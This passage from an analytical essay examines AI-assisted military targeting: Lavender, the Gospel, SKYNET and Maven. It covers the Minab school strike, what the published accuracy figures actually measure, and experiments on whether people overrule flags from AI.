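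OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military also said that year that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants as well as equipment. The military's description of Lavender as a database may still be accurate in a narrow sense, because a database can contain a column of scores. DHS similarly assessed ELITE only as a tool for extracting addresses. For the person flagged, it matters more whether an officer used the score to choose a target.

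The same lecture supports the military on another point, since the speaker stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions and the tools help them. The Post's sources likewise said the formal procedure required an officer to sign off on every recommendation.

### Agreed, disputed and unknowable

Both sides agree that the military has a system that combines intelligence about individuals, that analysts have used it when looking for targets, and that people formally approve the attacks. Within days of Abraham's article, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024). The military has also promoted the Gospel, announcing on 2 November 2023 that the system had helped to hit 12,000 targets in Gaza. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic, does not call these tools autonomous weapons, because a human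 separately decides whether to attack.

The main dispute is over how much the human checked. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously, and obtained documents. It reported that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a target from Lavender or the Gospel. Before the war, they needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

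That person told the Post that "in the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", and thought this acceptable in wartime. The problem, in that person's view, was that "they sometimes cut all the work". This account fits both the military's description of its rules and much of what the officers who spoke to Abraham said about breaking them. It is useful corroboration, though the two outlets may share some anonymous sources.

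Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who write about military AI, think the seconds-long review was probably misreported. Abraham's own article gives reason for caution, since the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of the time he personally spent, and he still needed an assessment of civilian harm before anyone could bomb the house. The shortest review in the Post's range is nine times as long. But the Post also has a source for the check that only confirmed the target was male, which could easily be done in 20 seconds. Practice most likely varied widely between units and weeks, and some junior targets probably received almost no scrutiny. There is no good basis for treating 20 seconds as the normal time for approving a target in Gaza.

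Spending longer on a target would not help if the approver checked the wrong thing. The Post's soldier said the military obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to match them to pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried nobody had confirmed that the people were still active Hamas members. Like ELITE's address score, a good match could help the army find a man but could not show that he was a fighter.

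The Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders could not tell from the reports they received whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same", said a former senior official, who doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew the difference. So in at least part of the system, the evidence was available, but its source was lost as reports moved up to commanders. The senior officers who accepted such reports could have insisted on a line stating the source, and they bear some responsibility for not doing so.

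Outsiders cannot establish other important facts. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how many of those attacks relied on a rating alone, or what the approver had on screen each time. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, also concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

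The death toll does not reveal how often Lavender flagged the wrong people. Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from combatants, and the Israeli military disputes its data. Even a perfect count would include deaths caused by other decisions as well as by wrong flags. If Lavender had never made a mistake, an army that bombed junior fighters at home and accepted 15 civilian deaths for each would still have killed many civilians. Much of the moral responsibility for what the officers described therefore lies with the commanders who set those limits.

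### The strike on the school in Minab

The flag in Minab marked a site rather than a person. The case is useful as evidence because investigators have worked out much about which reasons were missing and where they had ended up, although their report remains unpublished.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a July 2026 AP reconstruction, the building had belonged to the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound and the school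 collapsed.

Counts of the dead differ. AP reported that Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts, had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and put the full toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media's figure was 168 dead according to AP, but 168 children and 14 adults according to KEYT. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. The Airwars count of 157 is the most reliable minimum because it includes only people who have been identified.

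President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", without offering evidence, according to ProPublica. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-type Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Days later a US official confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the US military and probably to an intelligence error on the target list. In an interview before AP's July article, Trump still said, "I don't think it was us", and that he had not read the Pentagon's report. The administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

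### What Maven did

US forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, the company that also built ELITE. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes Maven as a single program that combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data. Personnel can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes rather than hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help staff to rank the options for hitting them, down to fuel and munitions. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents.

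This made a very large number of strikes possible. The US military hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg reported more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Maven can also recognise objects in images, but far less accurately than human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. That weakness probably mattered little in Minab, because the compound was a fixed site that the US military had already listed.

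According to Albergotti's sources, such a site normally comes from a target list that analysts prepare years in advance from intelligence and satellite images. US Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers check the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to ask for this. The sources did not know whether anyone did in this case.

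### The note that targeting staff never saw

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. That database still classed the building as an Iranian naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

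A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the information did not reach enough other agencies and staffs. The people who developed the targets did not know it was a school.

This happened in a system that was already unreliable. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had warned of long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address them and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

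Old imagery only partly explains the attack on the school. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. But Bloomberg later reported that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. If both reports are right, someone who examined even the old imagery closely could have seen a school. A recent photograph would still have helped, but the targeting staff also needed the analyst's assessment of the site, which was the best available reason not to attack it.

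Target vetting, an optional process in US doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target, gave commanders another chance to find the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

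Shanahan is right to place a duty on the command. The approver may have had no way to find a note in an unconnected system, which is a fair excuse for not knowing about it. It is a much weaker excuse for not asking when someone had last confirmed what the building was, since a commander can ask that about any target without access to other databases. If nobody asked because there were a thousand targets to hit that day, much of the fault moves to whoever ordered that pace.

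### Was AI to blame?

Early accounts mostly attributed the strike to human error rather than to the technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence, studied the images and compiled the target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in war.

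In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished review, citing officials involved in it, and gave AI a larger role. The most detailed available account of that report is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a newsletter strongly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the article, which lists AI as one of several failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the loss of staff who worked to protect civilians. A brief summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) also lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

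According to Erfan, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders reduced the Pentagon's civilian protection staff by about 90 percent, Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts also halted its work updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and that people there already knew the lists were out of date.

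The criticism of AI is that Maven, which staff used to prepare and vet proposed targets in minutes instead of hours, did not flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected it to. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature to look for such deficiencies.

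If Bloomberg's sources are right, this was automation bias, because staff took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked. Palantir's defence may be accurate about what it had agreed to supply, but the military still has to explain why its own personnel believed otherwise. Training them on what Maven did not check would have taken little effort.

The early and later accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it long before the war, so Albergotti is right that AI was not the source of the error. But his sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, when the investigation had barely begun, and mainly addressed how the school got on the list. Bloomberg's sources also described why nobody took it off. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had similarly suggested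 in July that AI can "amplify and institutionalize existing failures" without creating the faulty intelligence.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say how much difference Maven made. A slower campaign might have given reviewers time to find the school, but earlier reviews had missed it without that time pressure. Better software might also have found it, as Albergotti suggests, and some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. The case for blaming AI alone is very weak, and considerably weaker than the case for blaming the decision to strike at a pace that only software could support, with one civilian harm specialist left at Central Command. Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

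The full review might show whether anyone requested vetting, what the approving commander saw and who had assured staff that Maven would catch bad data. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official said that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). In November Newsweek described it as still unreleased. The Pentagon had taken less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what went wrong after a US drone strike killed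 ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

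## How often are the flags wrong?

No public record shows how often Lavender, SKYNET or Maven flagged the wrong people, and the agencies that used them may not know either. A few percentages have leaked or appeared in the press, but they measure different things. An approver who mistakes one for another could believe that nine in ten flags are right when fewer than one in ten are.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

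If a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 belong to the group being sought, and finds 9,000 of them, its precision depends on how many of the other 990,000 people it wrongly flags. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it wrongly flags 9,900, so fewer than half of the people it flags belong to the group. At 0.1 percent, it wrongly flags 990, and about nine in ten flags are correct.

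| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% | 99.8% |

A supplier could truthfully call the system "90 percent accurate" at any of these rates, because it always finds 90 percent of the group. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, it also classifies 90 percent of the whole population correctly, yet only one flag in twelve is right. The share of people classified correctly is an especially poor guide when the group is small, since a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99 percent of people correctly here.

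Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is the share of the group that the system finds, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. If only 1,000 of the million people belonged to the group, a system with the same r and a 1 percent false positive rate would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others. Its precision would fall from 48 percent to 8 percent without any change to the software. An agency that tests a system where the sought group is common can't assume the same precision where that group is rare.

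### Lavender's 10 percent

The 90 percent figure that Israeli officers gave for Lavender measured its precision. According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had already selected. This is a sensible way to estimate precision because it requires no guess about the base rate. If the result held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would put that number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

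The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) and Ynetnews also reported the 90 percent figure, but they add no independent support because both got it from the same six officers. The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of Lavender and has not endorsed the figure.

Lavender could have wrongly flagged 3,700 people and still had a very low false positive rate. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them civilians, so 3,700 wrong flags would be only about 0.16 percent of the people who did not belong on the list. The army could have said that the system correctly passed over more than 99.8 percent of civilians.

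The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as right. Abraham takes the other 10 percent to be people outside Hamas's military wing, but he describes the check as testing for affiliation with Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, so someone could work for it without being a fighter. One of his sources asked whether a person who helps Hamas unpaid, or who left it some time ago, is an operative. It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have missed its mistakes, such as flagging a man because he had his militant brother's old phone.

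Lowering the threshold, as officers reportedly did on days when they ran short of targets, would raise the error rate if people with higher ratings were more likely to be militants. Suppose that 20,000 people passed the original threshold and 90 percent of them were militants, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 more, of whom 70 percent were. The longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, compared with 3,700 if the error rate had stayed at 10 percent. The Guardian also reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters in the first weeks of the war, so the sample may not describe the version that produced the 37,000 names.

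Widening the definition of a militant can make a list look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 5,000 of the 37,000 people were police officers and civil defence workers, and that the army counted them as operatives. The list would wrongly include 3,700 people under the army's definition, for a precision of 90 percent, but 8,700 if only fighters counted, for a precision of 76 percent. The senior officer B. described such a change in definition but gave no numbers.

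The size of the list is weaker evidence of error than it may seem, although the list could still have contained thousands of the wrong people. The Guardian notes that before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, well below 37,000. But Lavender was also used to look for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* revealed a classified Israeli database with 47,653 names from the two groups' military wings. The database may include people who joined during the war, but it suggests that 37,000 names were not necessarily too many.

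### SKYNET and the search for a few couriers

SKYNET, the NSA's search for al-Qaeda couriers, had a much harder task because couriers are so rare. Popular Science calculated in *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that the first version's false positive rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 99,000 wrong flags across 55 million phones. The later version, at 0.008 percent, would have produced about 4,400.

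The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were. Even if 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which seems generous, the system would have found only 500 of them, because these rates come from a threshold that missed half. Couriers' phones would have made up about 0.5 percent of those flagged by the first version and 10 percent of those flagged by the later one. The slides contain no proposal to act against everyone above that threshold, and the analysts concentrated on the 500 phones with the highest scores.

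The test results were also fragile. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 random phones, so a rate of 0.008 percent amounts to eight phones. They had only seven known couriers for estimating how many the system would miss. If those seven belonged to one network and travelled in similar ways, using the other six to find the seventh would be easier than finding a courier from another network. The later version also did worse on the mean reciprocal rank, a different measure in The Intercept's leaked slides that averages one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking. The score fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

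Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained its algorithm, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. His criticism is more convincing than that headline, because nobody has shown that any strike was based on SKYNET, and outsiders do not know whether the NSA ever used the system, or later improved or abandoned it.

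### Maven's accuracy and the people in the car

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven, from Pentagon data published in 2024, concern objects in images. They reportedly put the software at about 60 percent and human analysts at 84 percent. No newer public comparison appears to exist, and the software has probably changed since. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Intercept, gives lower figures for the first Maven models, taken from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, those models were less than 30 percent accurate, and at times less than 10 percent.

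None of these figures measures how often flags are wrong. A score of 60 percent could mean that Maven overlooked many objects, that it reported many that were not there, or both. Overlooking a lorry is a very different mistake from labelling a school bus as a missile launcher, and an approver can't tell from a single percentage which is more likely.

A system can also identify an object correctly in an attack that kills the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack hit three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If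 his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more deadly?

Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. In the two years before, Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths.

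Most of that increase came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so deaths came from a higher average. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find targets faster. If so, it could have raised the death toll without making any individual decision less accurate.

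The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2019), the declaration lifted a requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, said that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". These looser rules covered only the last nine months of Shabibi's earlier period but all of the later one. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used private contractors more.

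The records may not be fully comparable either. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The later period may therefore combine evidence collected in different ways. The largest gap is that the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. The Intercept's article acknowledges these limits and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

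The analysis supports its claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, but it can't show that Maven increased the harm. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company would need the same undisclosed records to prove that.

### What the count of dead fighters measures

An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian revealed an Israeli database that records which militants the army believes it has killed. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The journalists concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians, or 86 percent if only the militants listed as certainly dead are counted as militants.

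Both totals are probably too low. The database leaves out fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group, while the health ministry's count probably misses many of the dead. When first asked for comment, the military did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without explaining how.

Lavender's error rate can't be calculated from the 83 percent figure, or from any death toll, because an army that identified every target correctly but killed five bystanders with each one would produce the same percentage.

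The database could still help to measure wrong flags if the army compared it with the names of people it had attacked because Lavender flagged them. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the database draws on the armed groups' own internal documents, which would make it a more independent check than rechecking phone records. The journalists could not verify those documents. Their copy of the database contained numbers but no names, so only the military could make the comparison.

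### Why mistakes rarely come to light

Measuring errors requires knowing the truth about the people flagged, but the available records often depend on the flag itself. Arrests, for example, are a poor check on police predictions. Suppose that 50 people on a heat list and 50 people off it each commit a shooting. If police watch the listed people more closely, they might arrest 30 of them and only 10 of the others. The arrest records would then make the listed group look three times as dangerous. Chicago police told RAND that they looked through the heat list for suspects after a shooting, which could have distorted arrest records in this way.

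Arrest records also include people who turn out to be innocent and omit offenders the police never catch. A prediction can also look wrong because it was useful. If an officer warns a man that he is in danger and he leaves town, the record will show a high score followed by no violence. Hospital records of gunshot wounds are a better test of predictions about victims, because they depend less on whom the police were watching, but they are much less useful for identifying who fired the gun.

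A living suspect can produce an alibi or challenge an arrest in court, but after an air strike, the force that killed someone usually decides how to classify that person. US Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. This was the first time it had confirmed any civilian casualties in Somalia, although it said it had killed 800 terrorists in 110 strikes there.

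An internal document about another strike, in August 2018, suggests that the grounds for such a label could be weak. The Intercept found that Africa Command had counted all four men in a vehicle as terrorists, although it had assessed only two as armed and had linked three to the armed group al-Shabab through unspecified "circumstantial factors". Amnesty International investigated and concluded that three of the four were civilians: a businessman and two well-diggers. Bolduc said that US forces treated any man of military age as a legitimate target if they saw him with suspected militants in an area thought to support the militants. Africa Command disputed his description but refused to explain its methods. If Bolduc is right, anyone who wrongly flagged a man seen with suspected militants would almost never discover the mistake, because US forces would use the same rule to classify the man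 as a militant after his death.

An Israeli intelligence source described a similar problem in Gaza, telling +972 Magazine that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, though an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. That makes the label questionable, though it does not prove that they were civilians. The army's Southern Command had estimated, without a list of names, that 17,000 militants were dead. The later database, which required a separate assessment of each person, listed about half as many.

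Corrections do happen, particularly when outsiders document who died. In August 2026 Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reported that a Pentagon review had accepted that two attacks in Yemen the year before killed more than 140 civilians. The United States has also admitted that its strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that Maven helped to identify the targets, but The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's role. A military that keeps no record of which targets came from software can't work out how often the software is wrong, even if it investigates every death.

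In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

### How often do people get it wrong without AI?

People choosing targets without AI also make serious mistakes. If the 2024 figures for Maven are right, human analysts misjudged about one image in six. The US-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars estimates that it killed at least 8,300. The fiercest urban fighting, in Mosul and Raqqa, took place in 2016 and 2017, so Maven could have played little or no part in it. These totals include bystanders as well as people mistaken for fighters, so they do not give a human error rate either.

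Software could plausibly prevent some of these deaths. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how forces harmed civilians. In some cases, nobody had noticed that civilians were in the area of fire. A program that alerted a crew to people they had overlooked could help even if it were often wrong, because a false alarm would usually cause only a delay. A program that supplies names for attack would need to be wrong far less often, because a wrong name could get a civilian killed.

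Nobody has published a precision figure for targets chosen by people to compare with Lavender's 90 percent. People might well do worse, especially when they are tired, frightened or grieving. But the number of mistakes also depends on the length of the list. If analysts picked 50 people by hand and were wrong about 20 percent of them, they would make 10 mistakes, while a list of 37,000 with a 10 percent error rate would contain 3,700. Before the war, the army never asked analysts to find 37,000 names by hand, although a defender of Lavender could argue that they would have made even more mistakes if it had.

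## Do people overrule a flag they cannot check?

A list with a 10 percent error rate would do much less harm if the approver caught most of the mistakes. Agencies rely on approvers to do this when they describe their software as decision support. Experiments and field studies suggest that people catch some wrong flags, mostly when they have evidence about the case that did not come from the machine. In an experiment where people had no such evidence, most went along with the machine when its answer differed from theirs.

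### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using a guide to the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

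The paper measures automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the bias because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the paper puts the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

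The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. If half of the advice was right, rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all trials would mean rejecting about nine tenths of it. Judging by the number of trials, the paper also probably counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The cadets had been right 77 percent of the time in practice, so many of the apparent rejections were probably cases in which a cadet kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

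The gap between cadets and civilians is more reliable, since both groups went through the same procedure, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but neither knowledge of AI nor attitude to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets did respond to their only clue about the adviser's quality, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

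The civilians also had less reason to trust themselves. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would get 50 percent, so many of them may not have been able to use the evidence on the screen. If they were guessing, they lost nothing by taking advice from a machine that might be more accurate.

The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, not serving officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss something because the AI did not report it, which is the mistake staff reportedly made over the school in Minab. The low error rates come from rounds in which participants could check the AI, so an officer who sees only a name and a rating has a harder task than any of them did.

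The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, these rates include changes from wrong to right, so the most knowledgeable people may have resisted good advice as well as bad.

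In the same survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came last, so the survey can't show which of these mattered.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said beforehand that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

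In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, both figures were about 67 percent. Accuracy in the first experiment fell from 72 percent to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. A reminder that mistakes could kill children did not prevent this. Participants also changed 65 percent of the identifications that a plain machine disputed in a text box, so the robot did not need to be lifelike to influence them.

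These results differ from the aircraft results partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas the cadets' figures seem to include many in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. Holbrook's participants also could not look at the symbol again, so they had only their memory of a very brief image to weigh against the robot's opinion. They never learned who had been right in earlier rounds, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless.

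In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, changing their answers was reasonable. Their mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. Participants who changed their answers had also been less confident in their first answer, averaging 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who kept theirs.

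The researchers suggest that people might defer less if they had to think for a while before seeing the advice. That may help, but their own participants, like the cadets, had already committed to an answer before seeing it. A first impression gives an approver a position to defend, but it is a poor substitute for evidence.

People may also defer more than they realise. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. These accounts are weak evidence about deference, because someone who deferred to a machine could still describe the decision as their own. Moral advice may also be easier to resist than a claim about what was in a photograph.

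### Child-protection workers and wrong scores

A technical fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see what officials do with wrong scores in real cases. In Allegheny County, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20, using government records to predict whether the children will end up in care or be the subject of another report. If the score for the risk of going into care reaches 18, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report. After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low.

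In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations suggest that the workers chose well, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

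They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They overruled the other 43 percent of the mistaken labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

The workers could avoid a wrong score's mistakes without noticing that it was wrong, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in records that were correct even when the tool had misread them. They did use the score, so they were not avoiding its mistakes just by ignoring it. Reports that deserved the mandatory label led to an investigation 58 percent of the time before the launch and 71 percent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions without a score. A recruit who has always had one may not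 read the records as closely.

In a randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together*) tested whether a similar score improved the decisions themselves. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to a county's child-protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and they could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random. They read out the new allegation before looking up the score, which was based mainly on the family's past contact with the service and did not take the new allegation into account. The tool did not show why a score was high or low, and workers did not have to follow the score.

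Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. A broader index of harm, based on hospital records, also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and needs to be replicated. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score quickly summarized the past, which let them concentrate on what had changed in the family.

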